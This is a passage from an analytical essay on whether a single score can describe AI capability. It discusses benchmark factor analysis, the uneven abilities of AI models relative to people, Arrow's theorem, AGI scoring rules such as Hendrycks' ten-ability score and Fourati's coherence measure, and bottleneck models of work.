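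Ho and colleagues nevertheless say that one number can't fully describe a model, and that splitting a test in two would roughly double its weight. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the scale should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these intervals depend on modeling assumptions, as they do for IQ.

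### Rising together without being even

None of these results show that AI systems are equally strong across tasks, relative to people. Suppose, for example, that people average 500 points on both a mathematics test and a visual reasoning test, with a standard deviation of 100 on each. Ten models take the tests, and each scores two points more on both than the model before it.

| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning |
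|---|---|---|
| Human average | 500 | 500 |
| Weakest model | 691 | 391 |
| Strongest model | 709 | 409 |
| Models' z-scores relative to people | about +2 | about −1 |

The correlation between the tests is exactly 1, so the first component captures all of the variance and one number fully describes the differences between these models. But every model is two standard deviations above people in mathematics and one below them in visual reasoning, with a jaggedness index of 1.5.

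The analysis misses the gap because of its first step, which measures each score from the average model. The human average never enters the calculation. If people averaged 300 on the visual test instead of 500, all ten models would be ahead of people on both tests, and the principal components would be exactly the same. In symbols, subtracting any constant *c* from one set of scores leaves the correlation unchanged:

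corr(*x*, *y* − *c*) = corr(*x*, *y*).

Test scores can also be uncorrelated when each model's abilities are even. Ten models that all scored within a few points of the human average on both tests would be almost perfectly even, but if the small differences between their scores were random, the correlation between the tests could be zero.

This is easy to overlook because human intelligence tests use the same population to calculate the correlations and to set the standard of comparison. Psychologists measure each person against the average person, whose abilities are therefore perfectly even by definition. With AI, researchers calculate the correlations among AI systems but compare each system with humans.

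Epoch AI accepts that its index reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems, not for people. It also publishes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which preserve some of the differences between a model's abilities. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each version, like the main index, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Each of those two models therefore gets the same score in every domain, whatever its real strengths, and a third model's scores show only how its balance of abilities differs from theirs.

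A "human level" on the general index is just as elusive. If people score *h* on a test, the model that matches them has a capability of

*C* = *D* + ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) / *α*.

The index that matches human performance varies by test and by group of people. On the ARC puzzles, the online workers' average of 64.2% corresponds to an index of about 148, while the science and engineering graduates' 98% corresponds to about 164. The second figure is rough because the curve is nearly flat so close to full marks. Even on this one test, a model at 155 would be ahead of the online workers but behind the graduates.

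The problem with using one number is clearest when people and models are placed on the same scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes nine groups of people as test-takers alongside the models. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single index can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test, so the Lab used four. In late August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On "fluid intelligence", which covers the puzzles, they were probably about level with skilled generalists but behind the experts.

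The need for more than one score is more certain than the four scores themselves. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test had a result, and the Lab had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill. Even with such assumptions, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently.

### Predicting from the whole profile

Factor analysis also misses any ability that every model has or every model lacks, because such an ability doesn't explain any differences between them. If no model could run a project for several months, for example, that shared weakness would not appear in the components. The ADeLe Team makes this criticism in a technical post, and adds that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that they are jagged. The second point goes too far, since the ten invented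 models differ along one dimension and are all jagged relative to people.

The team's alternative is to fix the list of abilities in advance. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) defines 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and features that make any question harder, such as its length. A written guide for each scale describes what a question at each level demands, from 0 for nothing to 5 or more. The researchers had GPT-4o apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 sets of tests, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

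They then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted how often each model succeeded as the demand rose, and summarized the curve as an ability level on the same scale. This gives each model a profile of 18 numbers that doesn't depend on which other models took the tests.

Researchers can predict whether a system will answer a question correctly by comparing its profile with the level of each ability the question demands. In an example from Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Comparing averages would predict success, because the system's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25.

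The same reasoning explains a puzzling set of real results. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had levels of 4.5 for quantitative, 4.3 for logical and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. Its scores on four tests that supposedly measure reasoning were very different:

| Test | Correct answers | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 90.5% | Typically 2, 1 and 0 on the three kinds of reasoning |
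| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning than GPQA |
| GPQA (science questions) | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning levels around 4, sometimes 5 |

To make precise predictions, the researchers trained a program on the demands of each question and whether the model had answered it correctly. They measured the program's accuracy by pairing a question the model got right with one it got wrong, and counting how often the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would be right for 50% of such pairs.

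According to the ADeLe Team, the program was right in about 82% of pairs when it had seen other questions from the same tasks. On tasks it had never seen, it was right in about 80%, ranging from 73% for a small Llama model to 85% for GPT-4o. The small drop is impressive because predictions of this kind usually get much worse on new tasks. Another review, *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, reports that on unfamiliar material the method also beat a language model trained specifically to make such predictions.

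An error rate of one pair in five is still too high for deciding whether to trust a system with a dangerous job. The unseen tasks were written questions, and the newest OpenAI model in the study was o1, so the figures are weak evidence of how current agents perform on long projects. An evaluator would also need human results on the same scales to judge whether a system surpasses people. But the method is structured well for a system with uneven abilities, because a great strength in one ability doesn't hide a weakness in another.

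Overlap in the abilities that tests require helps explain why their results correlate so well. The ADeLe Team examined 14 existing tests and found that most also demand abilities their designers didn't intend to measure. Nine of the tests had a validity score of 0%. If a supposed reasoning test and a supposed knowledge test both draw on the same mixture of skills, their results will agree even if the skills are separate.

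### Children with uneven IQ scores

Psychologists have long argued about a similar problem in people. An intelligence test for children combines several component scores into a full-scale IQ, and clinicians disagree about what that total means when the component scores differ widely. *PASS Theory of Intelligence and Its Measurement Using the Cognitive Assessment System* reports that some researchers interpret scores at several levels, while others conclude from repeated factor analyses that the total is the most valid score and that the components add almost nothing.

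In *Accounting for Intraindividual Profiles in the Wechsler Intelligence Scales*, Lenhard and Daseking (2022) tested whether the total score still predicts school grades. They used data on 2,570 children, nearly all from Germany, who had taken the widely used Wechsler test. They compared a "general ability" score, for reasoning with words, shapes and quantities, with a "cognitive proficiency" score, for working memory and mental speed.

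For most children, the separate scores barely improved on full-scale IQ as a predictor. But for elementary school children with an unusually large gap between the two scores, full-scale IQ lost its predictive value. For these children, cognitive proficiency best predicted reading and writing, while the lower of the two scores limited mathematics. Both camps could therefore be partly right, with the total working well for typical children and failing for the most uneven ones. The finding about uneven children needs confirmation because it may rest on a small group. The study had 686 elementary school children, and if an unusual gap means the most extreme 5–10%, only about 35 to 70 of them had one.

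*Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites* reports a similar finding, though about differences between short and long versions of IQ tests. For two of the tests it examined, IQ was less closely related to grades among people whose scores on the versions differed widely.

The result for children may not carry over to AI, so the fact that AI profiles can be far more uneven does not by itself show that a single score is even less useful for AI. GPT-5.4's gap of more than seven standard deviations between memory and visual reasoning would be almost unimaginable in a child. But a child with a poor working memory may struggle to learn to read for that reason, whereas a language model acquires its skills differently and can have tools that make up for some weaknesses. IQ also predicts grades within a fairly stable population, while developers replace their models every few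 months and train them on material that resembles the tests.

A comparable study of AI would check whether an index predicts performance on new work as well for the most uneven models as for the others. It would need many models and a measure of real work not used in the index. Epoch AI found that two models roughly tied on its index but differed on tasks from Epoch's own work. This is a reason to run the study, although a comparison of two models isn't enough to tell whether unevenness caused the difference.

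## Choosing a rule for combining abilities into one verdict

Suppose two systems take the same four tests. System A scores 95, 95, 95 and 20, while System B scores 70 on all four. Which one is better overall depends on how the evaluator combines the scores.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the scores, divide by four) | 76 | 70 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores, take the fourth root) | 64 | 70 |
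| Harmonic mean (divide four by the sum of 1/score) | 49 | 70 |
| Minimum | 20 | 70 |

The rules differ in compensability, the extent to which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Under the arithmetic mean, a lead of 25 points on one test cancels a deficit of 25 on another, so A's three leads of 25 outweigh its one deficit of 50. The geometric mean compares ratios. A's first three scores are each 1.36 times B's, for a combined factor of 2.5, but B's fourth score is 3.5 times A's, so B wins. Under the minimum, only a system's lowest score counts, so its strengths can't make up for its weakest ability.

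An evaluator who uses the arithmetic mean takes a definite position on how much a strength is worth, though the mean may seem neutral because it is so familiar. The verdict can also depend on how the tests are marked. The evaluator could mark the fourth test out of 200 instead of 100, or give everyone 20 free marks on it, without changing what the systems can do.

| Fourth test | Arithmetic mean (A, B) | Geometric mean (A, B) |
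|---|---|---|
| As before | 76, 70: A wins | 64, 70: B wins |
| Marks doubled | 81, 88: B wins | 77, 83: B wins |
| 20 free marks for everyone | 81, 75: A wins | 77, 75: A wins |

Rescaling the marks on one test can reverse a verdict based on the arithmetic mean, but moving that test's zero point cannot. The opposite is true of the geometric mean. Evaluators choose both the scale and the zero point when they score real tests. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, they set the zero point by deciding whether to subtract the 25% that guessing gets on average.

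### Arrow's theorem and words like "healthy"

The problem extends beyond these four rules. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about combining many people's preferences into one ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), no procedure for doing this can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, except in the simplest cases.

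The philosophers D’Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply the theorem to words such as "healthy". Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on her heart, her joints, her freedom from disease and so on. Each of these dimensions ranks people from best to worst, much as each voter ranks candidates, and "healthier overall" needs a rule that turns these rankings into one. "More intelligent overall" has the same structure. Applied to AI systems, the conditions are:

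- **Order only.** The rule uses the order of the systems on each ability. It ignores how far apart they are and never compares a gap in one ability with a gap in another.
- **A proper ranking.** The rule can compare any two systems, and if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Any profile.** The rule works for every possible combination of strengths and weaknesses.
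- **Agreement.** A system that is ahead on every ability is ahead overall.
- **Independence.** The verdict on two systems depends only on those two, so a third system can't change it.
- **No dictator.** No single ability always settles which system is ahead.

If there are at least three systems and two or more abilities (but not infinitely many), no rule satisfies all six conditions.

The simplest way to see the conflict is to try a majority vote among abilities. Suppose three systems rank as follows:

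| Ability | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | X | Y | Z |
| Writing | Y | Z | X |
| Planning | Z | X | Y |

If one system counts as better than another when it wins on most abilities, the verdicts can form a cycle. Among three systems, X might beat Y on mathematics and planning, Y might beat Z on mathematics and writing, and Z might beat X on writing and planning. Each system is then better than one rival and worse than the other, so none is best. Condorcet described this cycle among voters in 1785. Arrow showed that replacing the majority vote with another procedure only leads to violating another condition that a good rule should meet.

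### Which condition to give up

If all six conditions applied to "more intelligent overall", the phrase would be incoherent. Evaluators could say that one system was better at mathematics or at writing, but not that it was better overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find it implausible that most such words are incoherent, because people use them successfully all the time, so they look for a condition to drop.

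One way to try to avoid the impossibility is to relax the requirement that the rule handle any profile of abilities. A person with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning would be very unusual, so a rule for people might not need to cover such a case. A rule for AI does need to cover uneven profiles, because ones as uneven as GPT-5.4's on the children's intelligence tasks are normal for AI systems. Even for people, relaxing the requirement doesn't help much, since several weaker versions of it also lead to an impossibility.

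Another option is to accept the majority vote even when it produces cycles. A few philosophers think that "better than" can be cyclic, but most do not. An evaluator who said that A was more intelligent than B, B more intelligent than C, and C more intelligent than A would have trouble explaining what purpose the word "intelligent" served.

A third option is to accept that some systems can't be ranked. The natural rule is then dominance, Felten's standard, which a system fails if it has a single weakness. This rule is safe but leaves most comparisons open. It doesn't rank A against B, and still wouldn't if A's fourth score were 69. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that words like "healthy" leave so many pairs unranked.

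The last option, and the most useful for AI, is to give up "order only" and assume that the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful. If a ten-point gap on one test is comparable to a ten-point gap on another, the evaluator can weight the scores and add them. If the scores have a true zero and are never negative, the evaluator can instead raise each score to a power that acts as its weight and multiply the results. Either method satisfies the other five conditions, provided that no single test gets all the weight.

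But neither method determines the weights, so infinitely many rules are acceptable. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that comparisons of this kind are often vague. On their account, "A is more intelligent than B" is definitely true if every acceptable rule ranks A above B, definitely false if none does, and otherwise unsettled.

The vagueness shows up if A's developers gradually improve its fourth score. Under the arithmetic mean, A is ahead of B even with a zero on the fourth test. A ties B at 28 under the geometric mean, at 39 under the harmonic mean, and at 70 under the minimum. At 71, A is plainly the better system because it leads on every test. At 35, a reasonable person could judge either system more intelligent, and no particular score between 0 and 70 marks the point where A becomes more intelligent than B.

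When reasonable rules disagree about whether an AI system or humans rank higher overall, philosophers dispute whether the case is vague or there is no ranking. The difference matters to the theory of meaning, but on either view the practical advice to evaluators is not to announce a winner.

### Scores on different types of scale

Adding or multiplying scores assumes that they all carry the same kind of information, and often they don't. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, distinguish three main types of scale:

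| Scale | What the numbers mean | Everyday example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Only the order | Places in a race | A reader's ranking of essays |
| Interval | Order and relative size of gaps | Temperature in Celsius | A capability index with an arbitrary zero |
| Ratio | All of this, and a true zero | Length | Hours of work a system can complete |

The Epoch Capabilities Index is at best an interval scale, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Multiplying index scores would therefore be meaningless, and so would taking the geometric mean of z-scores, which can be negative.

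An evaluator can make mixed scales match in two quick ways. The first is to reduce everything to the least informative scale, keeping only the order of the systems on each test. This throws away information, since A would beat B by three tests to one whether its fourth score was 20 or 69. The second is to turn rankings into richer numbers, for example by counting how many rivals each system beats on each test. The result then depends on an arbitrary choice of rivals. With only A and B in the comparison, A wins by 3 points to 1. If the evaluator adds three mediocre systems that score below 70 on the first three tests and between 20 and 70 on the fourth, A gets four points on each of the first three tests and none on the last, making 12. B gets three points on each of the first three and four on the last, making 13, so B now wins although neither system has changed.

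*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that grades a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five domains. The average grade for the four cognitive domains gets half the total weight, and the grade for sensing and movement gets the other half. The grades are ordinal, so averaging them assumes without evidence that the step from 0 to 0.5 is as large as the step from 0.5 to 1. The weights matter even more, since a system with perfect cognitive grades and no body would score 0.5, but 0.8 if all five domains counted equally.

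Hedden and Nebel also discuss a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya that looks even worse than Arrow's. It applies when abilities fall into groups that are measured on different types of scale and can't be compared with one another. Under conditions much like Arrow's, plus a requirement that tiny changes in scores shouldn't reverse a clear verdict, one group has to decide everything, and the others can't even break ties. If mathematics were on a ratio scale and writing on an ordinal one, a verdict on "overall" ability would have to ignore one of them.

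Hedden and Nebel trace this result to a flaw in the theorem, which treats scores as numbers without units. If the numbers for all the objects' lengths double, the objects may have become twice as long, or someone may have switched from inches to half inches. The theorem requires the overall ranking to stay the same in both cases. That is right for a change of units, but a real doubling in length might well change which object is better. If the numbers keep their units, as in "5 kilograms", the requirement loses most of its appeal, and many ways of combining the abilities become possible again.

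Their argument makes the phrase "more intelligent overall" defensible, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate it. They don't defend a particular rule, and they suspect that different concepts need different ones. Someone who wants to combine hours of work with a ranking of essays still has to decide how many hours a better essay is worth. That decision may be reasonable, but it has to be based on the evaluator's purposes because the data can't determine it.

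### The ten-ability AGI score

The best-known attempt to score general ability as a single percentage uses the arithmetic mean. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading model of human cognitive abilities, and give each a maximum of ten points. An AI that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

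| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could learn something in one session, such as a person's name or a new balance sheet format, and recall it in a later one.

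*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes an advantage of a fixed list: a developer can't meet this definition by excelling at a favorable subset, because the theory named the ten abilities before anyone tested the system. The paper adds that the weights don't share the theory's independent origin, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for AI.

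Some of those weights are odd. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as drawing quickly with a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten main abilities equally to prioritize breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Changing one weight makes only a moderate difference to GPT-5's total. Counting memory storage double would lower it from 57% to 52%, and leaving memory storage out would raise it to 63%.

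Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its worst parts, which fits poorly with a total score that adds the parts up. They acknowledge that the total could mislead, because a system could score 90% with a zero for memory storage and still be severely limited by its "amnesia". They recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

The score is also limited as a test of whether a system is superhuman, because it caps each ability at ten points. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, and a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same mark. A total of 100% would show that a system at least matched a well-educated adult in every ability, but no total could show how far it exceeded that level in any of them. Because of the cap, strengths beyond that level can't compensate for weaknesses elsewhere.

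In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old, so this year's leading models have no official score. The 57% is a good example for testing rules, but it doesn't show how capable AI is today.

### A rule with an adjustable penalty

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean flatters uneven systems, because general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere. The proposed replacement starts from the generalized mean, a family of averages that includes all the rules in the first table. For scores *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ and an exponent *p*, it is

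*M*ₚ = [(*s*₁<sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*ₙ<sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*]<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

The exponent *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* approaches −∞. Systems A and B tie when *p* is about 0.4.

Instead of choosing one exponent, Fourati calculates the mean for every exponent from −1 to 1, plots the results as a curve, and takes the curve's average height. (The paper calls this the area under the curve, scaled so that a perfect system gets 100%.) An even system has a flat curve, while an uneven one has a curve that drops steeply toward the left. For Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, Fourati reports:

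| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole curve | 7% | 24% |

Fourati starts GPT-5 at 58%, although the ten scores in the table above add up to 57%. Changing the rule lowers the score from 58% to 24%, far more than doubling or dropping the weight of memory storage would change it, so the choice of rule matters much more here than the weight of the weakest ability.

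Fourati supports 24% as the more faithful figure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the second ARC test, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard test of language reasoning. This is weak support because percentages on different tests aren't comparable, and scores on an easier test would have been close to the arithmetic mean instead.

### What happens at zero

GPT-5's zero for memory storage causes a more serious problem. An unadjusted geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's overall score would be zero however good its other nine scores were. The harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati avoids both problems by replacing any zero with 0.000001, which the paper describes as a minimum detectable level of competence.

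That constant turns out to do much of the work. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other nine scores of GPT-5 multiply to 0.00726. The geometric mean is then

(0.00726 × *ε*)<sup>1/10</sup>,

where *ε* is the constant. If *ε* is 0.000001, the result is 15%. If *ε* is 0.01, which is still only one percent of human ability, the result is 39%. Each time the constant becomes ten times smaller, the geometric mean falls by about a fifth, and it never settles on a value other than zero. Nothing in the test results favors one constant over another, because a model that fails every memory task could have an ability of one in a hundred or one in a million.

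The constant's effect also depends on the scale of the scores. The paper's main formula scores abilities from 0 to 100, which makes 0.000001 a hundred times smaller relative to full marks than it is on a scale from 0 to 1. That would reduce GPT-5's geometric mean to about 10%. The published 16% matches the 0 to 1 scale in the paper's appendix.

Averaging over the curve softens the problem without removing it. Recalculating the measure from the ten published scores gives the following results, with the last row showing an imagined successor to GPT-5 that Fourati also considers, whose memory score is 30%:

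| Memory storage | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Average over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (constant of 0.000001) | 57% | 15% | 0.001% | 23% |
| 1% (constant of 0.01) | 57% | 39% | 9% | 36% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% | 54% |

Improving the memory score from almost nothing to 30% raises the measure by 31 points, and the first percentage point accounts for 13 of them. A model that could recall one item in a hundred would remember practically as little as one that recalled none, yet it would appear much closer to AGI.

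The range of exponents is also a choice. Fourati sensibly argues that lower exponents make nearly every uneven system score close to zero and higher ones hide serious weaknesses. But averaging only over exponents from 0 to 1 would nearly double GPT-5's result, from 23% to 45%.

The same difficulty appears within each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 seven points out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, even though it scored zero on one component, adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback on guesses). Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of the five components would give 19% instead of 70% with the original weights, and 5% with equal weights. Using a constant of 0.01, the figures would be 48% and 35%. Fourati concludes from such drops that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. These drops are better evidence that geometric means of scores containing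 zeros shouldn't be taken literally.

While the measure is extremely sensitive near zero, it is quite forgiving of ordinary weaknesses. The six test scores of the invented system and of the best people give these results:

| Rule | System | Best people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 80 | 75 |
| Geometric mean | 77 | 75 |
| Harmonic mean | 73 | 74 |
| Average over the curve | 77 | 75 |

The system scores less than half as much as the best person at running a long project, but it still comes out ahead on Fourati's measure. A system with a serious weakness can therefore pass a rule designed to expose weaknesses, as long as its score on the weak ability isn't close to zero.

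### A clear winner and an unclear one

Fourati also applies the measure to 17 tests from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, which covers four models from 2025. None of the scores is zero, so this is a fairer trial. Calculating the means from the published scores gives:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72 | 67 | 61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58 | 40 | 11 |
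| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 42 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 36 | 7 |

Gemini 3 Pro comes first under every rule. It doesn't dominate, because GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both very slightly ahead on one test of coding. But that test would need more than 94% of the total weight before Claude's arithmetic mean overtook Gemini's. On these tests, "Gemini 3 Pro is better overall" is about as definite as a claim about an uneven system can be. (The developer of the winning model chose the tests, which is a reason for caution about any wider claim.)

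The choice of rule determines whether GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks higher. GPT-5.1 leads on the arithmetic mean but trails on the other two rules. It trails mainly because it scored 3.5% on a test of finding items on a computer screen, while Claude scored 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 would also lead on the geometric mean.

On a difficult mathematics contest, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. This difference is probably trivial, and the arithmetic mean treats it that way, but the geometric mean gives it the same weight as a difference between 50% and 80%. Rules that penalize low scores more heavily give the most influence to the lowest ones, which are often the least reliable in relative terms because one lucky answer can double them.

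### When each rule is defensible

Each rule suits some way in which abilities produce results, so an evaluator can often choose one by asking what the system will do.

The arithmetic mean suits separate tasks whose values add up. If a company sends both systems 100 questions of each of the four kinds, and the scores are success rates, A will answer 305 correctly and B only 280. A's failures on the fourth kind don't spoil its answers to the others, so the company should prefer A. The weights should reflect how often each kind of question comes up and how much an answer is worth.

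If a job requires all four abilities and failures are independent, the chance of finishing it is instead the product of the four success rates, so A finishes 17% of jobs and B finishes 24%. The geometric mean suits this case because it ranks systems in the same order as the product. It needs scores with a true zero. If any score is zero, the mean is also zero, which is correct because the system can't finish the job.

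The harmonic mean is suited to averaging speeds. If the scores were pages per hour at four stages of editing, and every page had to go through all four in turn, A's average speed across the stages would be 49 pages an hour and B's would be 70, because A's slow stage takes up most of its time. There is less reason to use the harmonic mean for percentages of correct answers, where its main effect is to make low scores pull the average down sharply.

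The minimum is appropriate when one failure is disastrous or when an opponent chooses the task. An attacker who can steer a game of Go toward rings of stones exploits KataGo's greatest weakness, so its average strength is irrelevant. An evaluator testing whether a system is better than people at every task should use its smallest lead over people instead of its smallest score, because the lowest scores of the system and of people may come from different tasks. The invented system's lowest score is 40, for projects, while the lowest score among the best people is 65, for proving theorems. The system's smallest lead is −45, so it is not better than people at every task.

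Fourati leaves out exponents above 1, which give extra weight to the highest scores. As the exponent rises without limit, the generalized mean approaches the maximum. Using the maximum is reasonable when one success is enough and someone can check it, as with a new proof. Coey observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, which correspond to the two ends of this family of rules.

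None of this gives a rule for "superhuman overall" when the speaker has no particular use in mind. The best an evaluator can do then is try several reasonable rules and weights, and call the verdict clear only if they agree, as they do for Gemini 3 Pro against its three rivals. If they disagree, the verdict depends on the choice of rules and weights as much as on the systems. A strong general factor among AI models wouldn't provide a rule either, because it describes how models differ from one another, not how to weigh their strengths against human ones.

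Whatever rule evaluators choose, they should publish the profile of separate scores with the total. *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several cognitive abilities, finds that models with similar overall scores have visibly different profiles across its seven categories. Fourati, too, accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside the stricter measure. Evaluators should also state the weights, the human baseline and how they treated zeros, so that readers can use the separate scores to recalculate the total for a different purpose. Someone who knows only that A scored 76 and B scored 70 can't tell that A would be the wrong choice for a job that depends on the fourth test.

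## Finding the weak step that limits a whole job

A weak ability limits a job only if the job requires it and nothing can substitute for it. The invented system from earlier sections scores 40 for running a project over several months. This weakness makes no difference if a company asks the system to look for security flaws in one program at a time, but it could cancel out most of the system's strengths if the company puts it in charge of a year-long plan to rebuild the company's security.

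A weak step is a bottleneck when it limits the result of the whole chain of tasks. One Useful Thing describes systems as only as functional as their worst components. This applies the minimum rule from the previous section to jobs, but the rule is too strict for many of them, because a job can often succeed despite some poor work. How much a weak step harms the result depends on how the steps combine.

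### When errors multiply

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the seal in 1993. In the O-ring model, a job has *n* steps, each with a quality *q* between 0 and 1, and the quality of the result is their product:

*Q* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

If each *q* is the chance of getting that step right, and the steps are independent, *Q* is the chance of getting the whole job right. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a system is excellent at nine of them.

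| Nine strong steps | Weak step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

Making the nine strong steps perfect adds only four points to the result. Raising the weak step to 0.9, which is still worse than any of the others, adds 36.

Based on the model, an evaluator may also be able to find the bottleneck by having an expert do one step at a time and leaving the rest to the system. The result stays at about 0.46 when the expert takes over a strong step, but rises to 0.91 when the expert takes over the weak one.

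Some jobs often fail even though no single step is weak. A job with 100 steps, each done correctly 99% of the time, succeeds only 37% of the time. Catching mistakes before they spread makes such jobs more reliable. If a checker caught and fixed nine errors in ten, each step would be right 99.9% of the time and the whole job would succeed 90% of the time. On long jobs, noticing errors can therefore matter more than skill at any particular step.

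### When the slow step takes over

A weak step can also limit a job by being slow. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

Speeding up 90% of the work a hundredfold makes the whole job about 9.2 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the job would be only ten times faster, because the remaining 10% would still take as long as before.

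One Useful Thing describes how researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence from many medical studies. The system screened more than 146,000 citations, extracted the data and ran the statistics in two days, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. The researchers estimated that the same work would traditionally take about 12 work-years. But the system couldn't open supplementary files or email a study's authors for unpublished data. An expert still had to be involved because of these gaps, even though they caused fewer than 1% of the errors.

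This weakness prevented full automation but did little to limit the result. Twelve work-years is roughly 3,000 working days. If the expert's part took 1% of that, or 30 days, the whole job would take 32 days. The speedup would fall from about 1,500-fold to about 94-fold, which would still be an enormous gain for anyone who needs the reviews.

The slow step in a job may have nothing to do with ability. AI can suggest promising drugs faster than older methods, but clinical trials still need patients, who take time to respond to treatment. Although this delay limits what AI can achieve in medicine, it isn't evidence against calling a system superhuman, because human researchers face it too.

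### How easily one task replaces another

Economists use a more general formula that covers everything from jobs in which one task can fully replace another to jobs in which no task can. If a job has tasks with productivities *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and weights *w* that add up to 1, its output is

*Y* = (*w*₁*x*₁<sup>*ρ*</sup> + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>.

This is the generalized mean that Fourati used for test scores, but here the exponent *ρ* describes how production works. Economists usually convert *ρ* into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*), which is higher when more of one task can more easily make up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, they call the tasks weak links.

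Suppose a job has ten equally weighted tasks, and AI makes nine of them 100 times as productive:

| *ρ* | Elasticity of substitution | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 90 |
| 0 | 1 | 63 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| −3 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| −∞ | 0 | 1 |

Depending on *ρ*, the same improvement can multiply output by 90 or leave it unchanged. Predicting what an uneven system will do to an industry therefore requires assuming a value for *ρ*, and for most kinds of work nobody has a good estimate. The value also tends to rise over time as people find new ways to do without the scarce task.

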